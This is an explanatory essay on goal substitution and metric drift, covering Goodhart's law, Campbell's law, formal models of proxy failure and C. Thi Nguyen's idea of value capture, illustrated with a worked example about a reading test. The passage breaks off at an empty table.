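# Goal Substitution and Metric Drift: When a Measure Replaces the Goal It Was Meant to Track

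## Two ways a measure can fail a goal

Metric drift and goal substitution are two ways a measure can fail the purpose people adopted it for. In metric drift, people still want the same thing, but the measure tracks it less well than it used to. In goal substitution, the goal changes, and people now count a good score as success. Economists, anthropologists, philosophers and AI researchers have written about these failures, often under the name Goodhart's law. They disagree about whether these are two failures or one, and some doubt that changing a goal is a failure at all.

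Both failures begin the same way. A ministry wants children to be able to read. Reading is slow to observe across a whole country, so the ministry sets a test and counts the passes. The ability to read is the *property*, which is what the ministry wants, whether or not anyone measures it. The pass count is a *measure*, an observable quantity that stands for the property (many writers say proxy or metric). The *goal* is whatever the ministry counts as success, which at first is children who can read. Once money or careers depend on the pass count, teachers and officials start choosing whatever raises it. This is *optimisation*, and the term also applies when a computer adjusts an AI system until its score goes up.

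In practice, an official who discovers drift has a reason to look for a better test, but after a substitution she has none, because the test result has become the goal and the test measures that perfectly.

### From a broad idea to a score

*Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001), a political science paper, separates four levels that help show where each failure happens. The top level is the background concept, which is the full range of meanings people attach to a word such as "democracy". Below it is the systematized concept, the precise definition that one researcher or group adopts. The third level is the measure, a procedure for scoring cases, and the fourth is the scores themselves. Research also moves back up these levels, because a researcher who finds odd scores can repair the measure, revise the definition or even rethink the background concept.

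Their example is Mexico before 2000, the year the party that had long dominated the country lost the presidency and handed over power. Suppose a researcher gives that Mexico 5 out of 10 for democracy and a colleague objects. The colleague may think that the scoring procedure captures the definition poorly, or that the definition itself is a poor version of democracy. Better data could settle a complaint about the scoring, but not one about the definition. Nor could it end the long dispute over Joseph Schumpeter's procedural definition of democracy, which deliberately leaves out what governments achieve for their citizens.

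*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies the same four levels to the evaluation of generative AI. Suppose a company wants to know how much text its chatbot produces that demeans social groups. It first has to define such text by choosing the groups and listing the phrases that count, such as those likening a group to an animal or a disease. People then read the chatbot's outputs and count the phrases. If a reader points out that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational", she is disputing the definition. If a software bug drops one kind of phrase from the total, the measure is broken even if the definition is fine.

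Wallach and colleagues complain that much AI research appears to jump straight from a broad idea to a test. In one of their examples, mathematical reasoning, the benchmark MATH (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme) starts from "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath starts from what AI might contribute to mathematical research. Such benchmarks mostly lack a full statement of what observable behaviour would count as reasoning. That omission makes drift and substitution hard to tell apart, because if researchers later begin to celebrate something different, an outsider has no document to check whether the goal has changed.

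Metric drift breaks the link between the definition and the measure, so the scores no longer mean what they did even though the definition is unchanged. Goal substitution changes the definition or, more slowly, the broad idea. If a ministry redefines reading while parents keep using the word in its ordinary sense, anyone can compare the two meanings and object. Adcock and Collier note that the broad idea evolves, but that at any given time it is stable enough to limit which definitions people will find plausible. If parents and teachers also come to mean "passed the test" when they say that a child can read, that limit shifts and the new definition becomes harder to challenge.

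*Construct validity* is test designers' term for the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Under Adcock and Collier's rule, a validity check cannot catch both failures, because researchers are to judge scores against the adopted definition and keep disputes about the broad idea for a separate argument. A ministry that defines reading as passing the test has therefore made the test perfectly valid by this rule. Wallach and colleagues would also ask whether the definition reflects the most salient parts of the broad idea, and the ministry's definition would do badly on that question.

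### Goodhart's remark

Goodhart's law, the best-known statement about measures going wrong, began as a joke about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks increasingly adopted targets for money supply growth, hoping to control inflation. Money can be defined more or less broadly, and each country tended to choose the definition whose relationship with nominal national income had been most stable. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalled the episode in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short post on a central banking blog. He wrote that some deterioration was to be expected after the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74, but that the breakdowns seemed worst in exactly the measures of money that the banks had chosen as targets.

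At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he therefore offered "Goodhart's Law", which holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. He meant it as a humorous throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Looking back, he gave two reasons why it might hold. People under a new form of control have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet the target. The authorities also want to show that they have met their own targets, so they may tolerate manipulation they can see.

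In its original form, Goodhart's law describes drift, because it concerns a relationship between two separate quantities. Money growth stopped predicting inflation, but nobody proposed to redefine inflation as money growth, and people could still see whether prices were rising. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), a paper Goodhart co-wrote about algorithms that people have reason to manipulate, such as those that score credit applicants, keeps the 1975 wording. There too the two quantities remain separate, since a borrower repays or defaults whatever the algorithm predicted.

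The version most people now quote is shorter and looser. In *Improving ratings*, an anthropologist's study of auditing in British universities, Strathern (1997) wrote that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once people turn it into a target. She was building on Keith Hoskin, who had written much the same thing about accountability a year earlier. Her example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes less well between students the more everyone expects to get one. Her version omits the second quantity, so a reader can apply it to nearly any trouble that follows from setting a target.

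The American social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about public statistics, in versions that go back to 1969. He held that the more officials rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more their reliance distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. Some of his cases are plain drift, such as police forces that improved their clean-up rates by failing to record complaints. But in discussing the American "body count" in Vietnam, he described a new military goal, having bodies to count, which worked alongside the older goal of controlling territory or replaced it. In his account, the changed goal made the count a poorer guide to the war, and the pressure to produce bodies corrupted the conduct that the count was supposed to reflect.

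### A thousand pupils

An invented example shows the difference between the two failures. Of 1,000 pupils, 600 can read. In the first year 650 pass the reading test, and 580 of those (89%) can read. The ministry then ties school budgets to the number of passes, and teachers spend a year drilling pupils on the test's formats, the words it uses most often and how to guess when stuck. At the end of that year 600 pupils can still read, but 820 pass, and only 590 of those (72%) can read. Finally, the ministry announces that "can read" now means "has passed the test".

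| | Before drilling | After drilling | After the redefinition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils who can read | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Pupils who pass | 650 | 820 | 820 |
| Readers who pass | 580 | 590 | 590 |
| Non-readers who pass | 70 | 230 | 230 |
| Readers who fail | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Official definition of a reader | can read | can read | has passed |
| Readers by that definition | 600 | 600 | 820 |
| Test errors by that definition | 90 | 240 | 0 |

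The year of drilling produced drift. A pupil who could not read had a 17.5% chance of passing before it (70 out of 400) and a 57.5% chance after it (230 out of 400), while a reader's chance of passing hardly changed. The correlation between reading and passing fell from 0.81 to 0.52. After the drilling, 170 more pupils passed, but no more pupils could read than before. The ministry wanted pupils to read throughout, so it would consider these figures bad news if somebody discovered them. An *audit measure* could reveal the problem. This is a second measure of the same property that does not affect anyone's reward. For example, an inspector might pick 100 pupils at random, hand each an unfamiliar page and ask what is written on it. She would expect to find about 9 pupils whose reading contradicted their test result before the drilling, and about 24 after it.

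The redefinition changed the last three rows of the table without changing any child's ability to read. Officials can now report 820 readers and no error, which hides 240 pupils, the 230 who pass but can't read and the 10 who can read but fail. If the inspector returns with her unfamiliar page, she will find the same 24 mismatches, and the ministry can answer that she isn't testing reading as the ministry defines it.

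A goal is strictly *weakened* when everything that used to count as success still does, and some former failures now count too. The ministry would have weakened its goal if it had counted every pupil who either reads or passes, which gives 830. Its actual definition adds 230 pupils but excludes 10 who counted before, so it is only roughly right to say that the ministry lowered its standard.

A school programme in Texarkana, in the United States, paid outside contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores improved, and the contractors were found to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. By Campbell's account, they defended themselves by saying that the agreed goal had been defined as better scores on that one test. Most people thought the affair scandalous. The contractors had tried to substitute the measure for the goal after the fact, and this failed because others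 still had the original goal in mind.

### The property that is still there

In *The Pigeon and the Pope*, a 2026 essay on the blog Latent Self-Expression, a writer who introduces himself as João says bluntly that substitution is the worse of the two failures. His example of the ordinary failure is a company that judges customer satisfaction by response time. Staff learn to close requests quickly without solving anything, so response times improve while satisfaction falls. The company could still adopt a better metric, he writes, because "the thing is still there to measure." He considers the worse case to be "a goal that gets swapped for a weaker formulation that optimization can satisfy."

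The essay has no data of its own, but its claims are worded clearly enough to test against the classroom example, and some go further than the example supports. João writes that once the swap is complete there is no longer an underlying property for the measure to approximate. That is false in the classroom, where 230 children who passed still cannot read when they need to, even though the ministry no longer takes an official interest in whether they can. He also writes that "a goal you can't fail at has no content". After the redefinition, the test can no longer fail as a test of reading, but pupils can still fail the test, and 180 of the 1,000 do, just as before.

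João's own cases, though, are general intelligence and human flourishing, which have no test comparable to handing a child an unfamiliar page to read. People who agree on whether a child can read may still disagree about what either of those terms means. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes a related point in *Recursive Goodhart's Law*, arguing that it makes little sense to complain that a metric misses the true target unless there is one. When the broad idea is itself unsettled, a critic who objects that the goal has been swapped may only be defending her preferred definition.

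### Three views

Some writers hold that Goodhart's law already covers everything in the table. They say the law has several mechanisms, and that a redefinition either results from one of them or is another case of the same gap between what people want and what they pursue. Others treat replacing the goal as a separate failure. Their view comes mainly from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who uses the term *value capture* for cases where an outside, simplified statement of a value comes to dominate someone's reasoning.

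Others think that redefining goals is normal and often right. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap recommended *explication*, the deliberate replacement of a vague concept with an exact one, and Adcock and Collier say researchers routinely do something similar. Scholars who defined democracy by its procedures noticed that some countries in Central and South America would score well even though their armies kept whole areas of policy out of the elected government's control. So some scholars added a requirement that elected governments have real power to rule. As in the ministry's case, the scores prompted a change of definition, but this change made success harder to claim, and most scholars in that tradition accepted it as an improvement.

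Choosing between these views is partly a factual question. If the property survives a redefinition and an audit can still find it, the swap seems repairable by the same means as drift, which favours the writers who want a single law. Much also depends on why people pursue the measure. A teacher who drills the test may have forgotten that the goal was reading, or may remember it but fear for the school's budget. The pass count is 820 in both cases, but only the teacher who forgot would keep drilling after the budget rule was removed.

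Other disagreements concern how a goal changes and who changes it. In an *open revision*, the ministry might publish the new definition, give its reason and admit that 230 non-readers will now count as readers. It could also change the meaning without announcing it, and someone can defend redefinition without defending that. In the example, the ministry itself chose to rewrite the definition, though the schools had strong reasons to want the change. It matters a lot whether those being judged can bring about such a change themselves.

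## The view that Goodhart's law covers both

Writers who think Goodhart's law covers both goal substitution and metric drift argue that the two have the same cause. In their view, whether pupils learned tricks or an official rewrote a definition, they were responding to the same pressure to raise the measure, and much the same precautions would have helped. Most of the theory also supports this view, including a classification of how measures fail and proofs about how badly they can fail.

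### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the failures into four mechanisms. It expands Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates each mechanism with an example about height and basketball.

In *regressional* failure, the measure is the property plus something else, so anyone who selects for high scores also selects for that other thing. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who is 6 feet 3 inches tall.

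*Extremal* failure happens when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down far outside it. For example, the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8 feet 11 inches and needed leg braces to walk. Sometimes this happens because the people who set the measure fitted too simple a formula to the cases they had. In other cases, the world works differently at the extreme, as wind does above a certain altitude.

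In *causal* failure, the measure and the property are correlated, but raising the measure does not raise the property. Someone who wants to be taller might take up basketball because basketball players are tall. An intervention can also destroy a relationship that people understood correctly. A company that builds windmills where the wind is strong may build so many that the wind drops.

*Adversarial* failure occurs when other people with their own aims learn which measure counts and act on it. Aspiring professionals might lie about their height, for example. Manheim and Garrabrant include "cobra effects" here, named after a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

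The remedies differ for each kind of failure. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends still choosing the top score when the only problem is regressional, but expecting less from it. An audit measure, a second measure with independent errors, will show how much less. Stopping short of the highest scores helps against extremal failure. Causal failure disappears if people choose among existing cases without changing them. Garrabrant suggests little for adversarial failure besides keeping the measure secret.

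The categories overlap, and the right one can depend on whose goal it is. Drilling pupils for a test is a causal failure if a ministry orders it, because the ministry itself broke the link between the measure and the goal, but an adversarial one if teachers do it to protect their budgets.

### What a high score predicts

A simple model illustrates regressional failure. Let V be the amount of the property a person has, and let the score be M = V + E, where E is an error unrelated to V. Suppose V and E both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of any score comes from the property and half from error. A score of 3 therefore predicts V = 1.5, and a score of 6 predicts V = 3.

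This measure overstates the property, V, but it is still useful because a higher score always predicts more of V. The top 1% of scorers average about 1.9 on V, whereas the top 1% selected directly on V would average 2.7. Ranking people within the top group of scorers is harder, because the correlation between score and V is 0.30 there, compared with 0.71 in the whole population.

The error could instead have a heavy tail, which means that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Its mean and standard deviation can stay the same. (The figures below use an error whose probability density is proportional to 1/(1 + E²)².) The correlation in the whole population is still 0.71, so anyone who checked only that figure would see no difference between the two measures.

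| Score | Expected V with normal error | Expected V with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

A score of 10 could come from V = 5 and an error of 5, or from V = 0 and an error of 10. With normal errors, the even split is about 72 billion times likelier, because two large deviations are far more probable than one enormous one. With the heavy-tailed error, an average person with an error of 10 is about 18,000 times likelier than the even split. In that case, the top scorer almost certainly got there by error, and as scores rise further, the expected V falls back towards 0, the population average.

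### Useless and harmful optimisation

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) generalizes this result. It examines how the correlation between score and property among the top scorers changes as selection gets stricter. In the *weak* form of the law, pushing the measure further becomes useless. In the *strong* form, it becomes harmful because that correlation turns negative.

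The tails of the distributions determine which form appears. In one example, the property V is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, whose tail is fairly thin, stricter selection raises the average V up to a point. Past that point, the average stays flat and the correlation is exactly zero. If the errors follow a power law, which has a heavy tail, the average V rises at first, then falls sharply and ends where it would have been with no selection.

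Intuitively, the fall occurs because a person with little V needs a larger error to clear the bar, and under a power law, the larger an error has to be, the further it tends to overshoot. So among the people who clear the bar, those with the least V tend to have the highest scores.

When V has a heavier tail than the error, the correlation between V and the measure among the top scorers approaches 1. When both are normal, it falls to zero, but extremely slowly. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit of selecting no more strictly than about the top half when the correlation in the whole population is 0.9. By the same limit, safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

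Even so, none of the cases so far leaves people worse off than if they had ignored the measure. As long as the error is unrelated to V, a person with more V is always at least as likely to pass any cutoff, so the selected group's average V can't be lower than the population's. The blog post *Constructing Goodhart* tries to build a model in which optimising a nearly right measure gives worse results than not optimising at all, and finds that random noise doesn't produce this outcome.

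Selecting on a measure can do real harm when the measure's error depends on V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which errors average zero and have the same spread at every level of V, but have heavier tails where V is worse. As selection tightens, the average V falls without limit. They also simulate a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how addictive its suggestions are. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the designers' measure and users' satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, produced a satisfaction of only 986, while another version would have produced 56,539. They present the simulation as an illustration, and it is not evidence about any real platform.

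Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and classify outcomes by what happens to V itself as the bar keeps rising:

- There is no Goodhart effect if the score stays correlated with V and V approaches its maximum.
- The effect is *benign* if the correlation fades but V approaches its maximum anyway.
- It is *weak* if V stays stuck somewhere below its maximum.
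- It is *strong* if V falls to its minimum.

This definition of "strong" is stricter than the one in the 2024 paper. The power-law case in which V returns to its average is only weak under this definition, although it was strong under the earlier one.

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that when V and the error are both normal and V varies more, the effect is benign however the two are related. The simple model above, where the two vary equally, behaves the same way, since V rises by half a point for every extra point of score. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, the effect is strong. V cannot go below zero, and the errors are largest where V is smallest, so the people with the highest scores have almost none of the property. Oddly, V falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. With one tail, raising the score threshold tenfold cuts the expected V to a hundredth of what it was, and with a lighter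 tail, to a thousandth.

The proof assumes this pattern of dependence, so it shows what can happen but not how often. But the pattern is easy to recognise. For example, the pupils who read worst may well have the most to gain from learning how to guess.

### When the measure leaves something out

Scarce resources can do harm even without random error. *Constructing Goodhart* uses the old story of a Soviet nail factory that planners judged by the number of nails it made. The factory can raise the count harmlessly by buying more machines, or it can shrink the moulds and make smaller nails. The post argues that managers have probably already made every improvement that requires no trade-off, so any further increase in the count must reduce the nails' size or strength.

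In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth examines a formal model of this problem by the AI researchers Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which people value several things and the measure includes only some of them. They prove that, under certain assumptions, fully optimizing the measure drives everything it omits to the lowest possible level. In Neth's example, happiness and beauty count equally, but resources are limited and a planner can measure only happiness. The planner ends up with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This is worse for a society that started with 3 of each, a total of 6, but slightly better for one that started with 2 of each, a total of 4. So the theorem alone doesn't show that pursuing the measure makes things worse, because that depends on the starting point and on how low the omitted things can go.

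Neth offers this analysis to explain what goes wrong in Nguyen's cases of value capture, which are the main support for the rival view. If a simplified value does harm by leaving things out, the ordinary theory of proxies already explains that harm.

### One mechanism in offices, brains and animals

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) present the most ambitious version of the unifying view in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They call the shared phenomenon "proxy failure". In their scheme, a regulator has a goal and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for it. They argue that pressure towards failure arises whenever the agents' rewards or survival depend on the proxy and the system is complicated enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that don't advance the goal.

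In Hanoi in 1902, French colonial officials paid a bounty for dead rats and then, when the corpses became a nuisance, for the tails alone. People soon saw live rats without tails in the city, and some residents began breeding rats for the bounty.

The same pattern can appear without any intent. John and colleagues treat dopamine in the brain as a proxy for the value of an action. An addictive drug raises dopamine directly, which strengthens the habit of taking it regardless of the drug's effect on the person. Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats, and one biologist watched 18 newborn opossums race for 13. Speed is a proxy for health here, so a weak infant with overdeveloped forearms can beat a healthier rival.

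John and colleagues reduce Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms to this one. Acting on the faulty inference behind a regressional or extremal failure affects the world, as causal and adversarial failures do, so these failures are not merely errors of inference. Causal and adversarial failures differ only in who or what raises the proxy.

They don't claim that proxies always fail. A firm whose internal targets drift too far from profit will go bankrupt, so its managers have a reason to fix the targets. They also don't claim to have a complete theory, and write that the link between a system's complexity and proxy failure is a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing, and that it is unclear what a formal model of the single mechanism would look like. The account shows convincingly that many fields have run into similar problems. It is weaker evidence that one law governs them all, because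 much of the similarity comes from describing the cases in the broad terms "regulator", "agent" and "goal".

### Goodhart's law one level up

John and colleagues also give the main argument for treating a changed goal as an ordinary case of Goodhart's law. Suppose a company wants profit and judges its sales department by revenue. The department wants revenue, so it judges its staff by the number of calls they make. Each level's measure is the goal of the level below. Oliver Braganza, one of the four researchers, extends the chain upwards in a University of Bonn interview, *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), where he points out that profit and consumption are themselves only proxies for welfare.

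A definition can also be a proxy. When a ministry defines being able to read, its definition stands in for what parents and employers want, just as the test stands in for the definition. If officials gain by reporting more readers, they have a reason to prefer a definition that counts more children as readers. If they adopt one, the reported number goes up, the children read no better, and the definition has drifted away from what parents and employers want. Manheim and Garrabrant already have a name for this, "metric manipulation", in which someone sets the measure directly and leaves everything else unchanged.

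The argument can be tested. If it is right, people who write a definition and are judged by its results should tend to revise it in ways that make those results look better, and this tendency should be absent when they have nothing at stake. Defenders of a single law can say that it was never meant to cover revisions such as the stricter definition of democracy.

### What the models hold fixed

The problem with this argument is that every formal result supporting it keeps V fixed. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a breakdown between a proxy and "a goal which the optimizer intends". El-Mhamdi and Hoang give every option a "true" score, as do Majka and El-Mhamdi, and Neth assumes a true utility function. These models allow the gap between M and V to grow, but none of them describes a change in V itself.

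A substitution removes the gap in the simple model, as it did in the classroom example. If the ministry decides that the score is what it wants, V equals M and the correlation is 1, so by the formulas there is no Goodhart effect. The result would be the same if the ministry still cared about reading and had built a flawless test of it.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the cobra effect, the agent's goal does change, because a reward adds the regulator's measure to what the agent already wanted. The regulator still wants fewer cobras.

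John and colleagues are more flexible, because their account is verbal. They allow that in science or in markets the goal may be a social agreement that changes over time. They attribute goals to animals and brains only "as if" they had them, as a convenient way to describe the evidence. This flexibility makes it harder to tell a failed proxy from a changed goal. In one of their examples, the artificial sweetener aspartame triggers the taste receptors that evolved to find sugar. If the goal is to take in energy, the receptors have failed, but for people who drink diet cola to get sweetness without calories, the same response is a success. John and colleagues accept that calling anything a proxy failure means first assigning a goal to the system, and they add that the only "tangible footprints" goals leave in the physical world are proxies.

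The peacock's tail raises a similar question about whether a proxy can become valuable in its own right. According to a theory that goes back to the biologist Ronald Fisher, once a preference for long tails is common, a peahen that preferred short tails would have short-tailed sons that other peahens would reject. A long tail therefore helps a male's offspring to reproduce, even if it no longer indicates health. In a commentary printed with the article, George Ainslie makes a comparable point about people. He writes that a proxy that makes a good story may become a goal itself, and he thinks that human goals depend on what people find rewarding now, whatever evolutionary purpose the reward once served.

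Defenders of a single law have a good reply. The mathematics requires a fixed V, but V can be anyone's, even if nobody in power still pursues it. Neth's utility function, for instance, can represent moral, aesthetic or personal value. A modeller can therefore set V to what parents wanted when the ministry introduced its test. The ministry's new definition then enters the model as one more measure, and the full gap reappears. On this reply, the perfect correlation resulted from choosing the wrong V.

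That works for reading, but less well when the earlier goal was itself in doubt. If a modeller fixes V at the older, procedural definition of democracy, the improved definition counts as an error. To avoid that, the modeller has to decide that the scholars' revision was an improvement and the ministry's was not, and Goodhart's law doesn't help with that decision. Defenders can answer that a law about measures was never meant to settle what people ought to want. But then the law can explain why a goal came under pressure to change, and can't be used to judge whether the change corrupted the goal or corrected it.

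## The view that replacement is a separate failure

Those who treat replacement as a separate failure argue that a better measure does not help once people have stopped wanting what it measures. They draw on sociology written decades before Goodhart's remark about monetary policy, and on more recent philosophy. The sociologists studied organisations rather than measures, and tried to explain how people who set out to serve one purpose ended up serving another.

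### Means that become ends

Sociologists call the process goal displacement. The reference entry *goals-displacement* credits Robert Michels, who studied the German Social Democratic Party, with noticing it first. It adds that the new goals often serve the interests of an organisation's employees.

In a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, the American sociologist Robert Merton described how replacement can happen without anyone seeking an advantage. Large organisations need officials to behave predictably, so they train them to follow rules strictly. In time the officials come to value the rules for their own sake, even where following them defeats the purpose. One of his cases was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who had flown over the South Pole with the American explorer Richard Byrd. US officials refused him citizenship because Byrd's expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence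 they required. The officials applied the rule correctly but no longer considered its purpose.

Warner and Havens (1968), in *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals*, connected displacement with goals that are hard to observe. A church that wants to deepen people's faith can't check its success the way a roads agency can check that a road has been built. Its leaders may watch attendance and donations instead, and after enough years they may plan almost entirely around those measures.

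Kerr (1975), writing about badly designed reward systems, repeats the observation that official goals are "purposely vague and general" and leave open how anyone should achieve them. But he mainly discusses organisations that reward the behaviour they are trying to discourage, where members do whatever brings the reward, or at least pretend to. The people who designed the rewards still want the behaviour they fail to reward, and they could get more of it by paying for it. Payment would not work on Merton's officials, because they were not following the rule for money.

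### Audits at arm's length

In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power made a similar distinction for audits, which by the 1990s had spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. He thought audits could fail through decoupling, in which an organisation keeps the audit separate from its work, or through the opposite, colonisation, in which the audit changes what the organisation is trying to do.

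Suppose inspectors start auditing a university department's teaching. If the department decouples, one lecturer fills in the forms and the others teach as they always have. The forms contain little information about the teaching, so they mislead the inspectors, but the department's goal is intact. In a colonised department, lecturers plan courses around what the forms can record, and come to think that a course with complete paperwork is a good course. They would carry on in the same way if the inspectors never came back, whereas the decoupled department would no longer have a reason to fill in the forms.

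The evidence for either effect was thin for a long time. Troupin and Put (2010) review the literature on public audit and list both worries, along with the complaint that managers focus on audited items and neglect the rest. They concede that these concerns lack empirical support. Anthropologists have been more confident. In *Audit Culture Revisited*, Shore and Wright (2015) argue that audit procedures are redefining accountability and good governance, which would mean that the general concepts have changed and not just one department's habits.

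Power later offered a mechanism in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*. He argues that staff acquire new dispositions by keeping an audit trail, the record that lets an outsider check each step of their work. He doesn't assume this is bad, and allows that an audit trail may strengthen an organisation's values.

### Value capture

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) gives the fullest account of how a measure can replace a goal. It opens with a relative of Nguyen's who went on holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits (wristbands that count steps). The friends wouldn't go to the opera with her because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

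He says that value capture happens when three conditions hold:

1. An agent has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. The agent is in a setting, often an institution, that presents an explicit statement of some value, usually one that is simplified, standardised or expressed as a number.
3. That statement, unmodified, comes to dominate the agent's reasoning about what to do in that part of life.

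An agent can be a person or a group, and can be captured with or without consenting. Many people buy a Fitbit because they hope it will capture their values. But the word "unmodified" matters a great deal. Nguyen learned to love jazz from a friend, and at first he listened for what she listened for. Over the years he found out what moved him. He got the value from outside, as people get most of their values, but he adapted it, so he doesn't count this as capture.

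He also does not count the controlled use of a proxy as replacement. Suppose a woman wants to feel well and move easily. That goal is hard to act on when she is busy, so she aims for a number of steps each day. After a few months she asks whether her body works better and whether she is happier, and she keeps, changes or drops the target depending on the answer. A walker captured by the target keeps going even when the steps hurt his knees. On an ordinary day an observer couldn't tell the two apart, because both are trying to reach the same number. They differ in what they do when the number stops serving its purpose.

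Capture can also be hard to see from what people say. In *wholesale* capture, people describe their values differently afterwards, like someone who chose a career for joy and now says he is in it for the money. In *application* capture, they still profess the old value but use the metric to judge whether they have achieved it. Nguyen's example is an academic who says she cares about truth and understanding, but judges her articles by their citations and the rank of the journal, and then writes more like the ones that did well. Her answers to a yearly survey about her goals would never change.

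Nguyen suspects that application capture is as common as wholesale capture, but this is an impression. He reports hearing from many people who started wearing a Fitbit for health or happiness and realised years later that they had forgotten about both. His evidence that capture happens at all comes mainly from other people's fieldwork, especially a study of applicants to American law schools and the rankings they consulted.

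Another of his cases is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, the committee behind it published a long report warning that the ranking was a gross simplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to improve their rank, although doing so brought no concrete reward. This makes the case stronger evidence of replacement than one involving money, but it isn't conclusive, since a government may want a better rank for prestige without changing its idea of a good life for its citizens.

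Value capture and goal substitution overlap but are not the same. Someone who had no settled goal can be captured without substituting one goal for another, because she can take the metric as a shortcut instead of working out what she wants. A ministry that redefines reading as passing its own test has substituted its goal but hasn't been captured, because it wrote the definition itself. Teachers and parents who then adopt that definition have been captured.

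Nguyen uses a separate term, *value swamping*, for cases where goals that a large group works out together crowd out its members' richer ones. In a lightly fictionalised example from his own university, humanities staff agreed to push for 5% more faculty posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He would also have liked to push for creative work and a wider range of intellectual interests, but nobody knew how a changing set of representatives could track those over the years. The group set these targets itself, and it chose what it could count because it was large and its campaign was long.

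### What is wrong with being captured

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Value capture*, notes that Nguyen's article never mentions Goodhart's law and draws the contrast itself. It describes value capture as one mechanism behind Goodhart effects, but says it differs from many of them because the person's values change. Its example is karma, the points that forum members receive when others like their posts. One member may seek karma because she takes it as a rough sign that her posts are good, while another may want karma for its own sake.

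The post then questions why a member who values karma for its own sake would be worse off for pursuing it. The usual objection to a bad proxy is that people get less of what they want, but she is getting exactly what she wants.

Nguyen replies that people need to be able to adjust their values. He borrows from the philosopher Elijah Millgram the idea that we learn what to value by trying out a goal and noticing how life goes under it. Interest and engagement count in the goal's favour, and boredom and misery count against it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried, like most beginners, to move up the standard difficulty scale, and it made him miserable. He began looking for elegant climbs instead, tried to do them with as much control as he could, and came home restored. A captured climber wouldn't have made that change. A Fitbit's owner also can't change how it counts steps, so she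 has to accept or reject its definition of exercise as a whole.

Nguyen doubts that better metrics would solve the problem, because institutions need measures that people with little in common can all apply in the same way. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was as much land as would support an average family, so it covered less ground in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only local people could say how much. Distant officials couldn't administer a unit like that, and the acre replaced it. But nobody can work out from acreage alone whether a family can live on the land, however accurate the survey.

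He doesn't think capture is always wrong, and he thinks a clear shared target may be worth the drawbacks when the goal is stopping climate change or raising vaccination rates. He mentions two other possible harms but doesn't develop them here. The first is that people lose ongoing control over their own values, and the second is that explicit statements lack the detail to express what people care about. He says he is undecided about the first.

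This argument is instrumental, as Nguyen himself says. It holds that values that fit a person's circumstances are better because they help her flourish. A defender of a single law can therefore accept the argument and treat her values as a proxy for her flourishing, and a captured value as a bad proxy, one level further up the chain that John and colleagues describe. As long as boredom and misery are evidence about how her life is going, her values can fail to track her flourishing.

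Explaining the harm of capture doesn't require a separate theory, but capture may still need a separate remedy. A controlled user will change her target when shown that her step count has stopped tracking her health, while a captured user may accept the same evidence and go on counting steps.

In his later book, *The Score*, Nguyen also considers whole institutions. *The Score by C. Thi Nguyen*, a reader's published notes, contrasts the compromiser with the captured. A compromiser uses the language of metrics to get things done but keeps her own values separate, while a captured colleague has no values separate from the metrics. If the captured are more successful, they gain power and use it to promote the metrics further. On this account, an institution's goal can change even if none of its members changes their mind, because the people who held the old goal lose power to people who never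 held it. Individuals can still stop following the metrics. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, the book opens with Nguyen abandoning his own profession's metrics to follow his curiosity, which at the time looked likely to ruin his career.

### When the goal moves to the measure

Let G be the set of outcomes that count as success, and T the set that score well. In the classroom example, G is the pupils who can read and T is the pupils who pass. Drilling illustrates Goodhart's law: it changed which pupils were in T but not the standard for G, so a smaller share of the pupils who passed could read. Substitution instead redefines success as passing, which makes G equal to T, so 100% of the pupils who pass count as successes by definition.

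The share by itself can't show what happened, as a comparison of four possible positions after the year of drilling makes clear.

| What the ministry does | Pupils in T | Pupils in G | Share of T in G | Pupils in only one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
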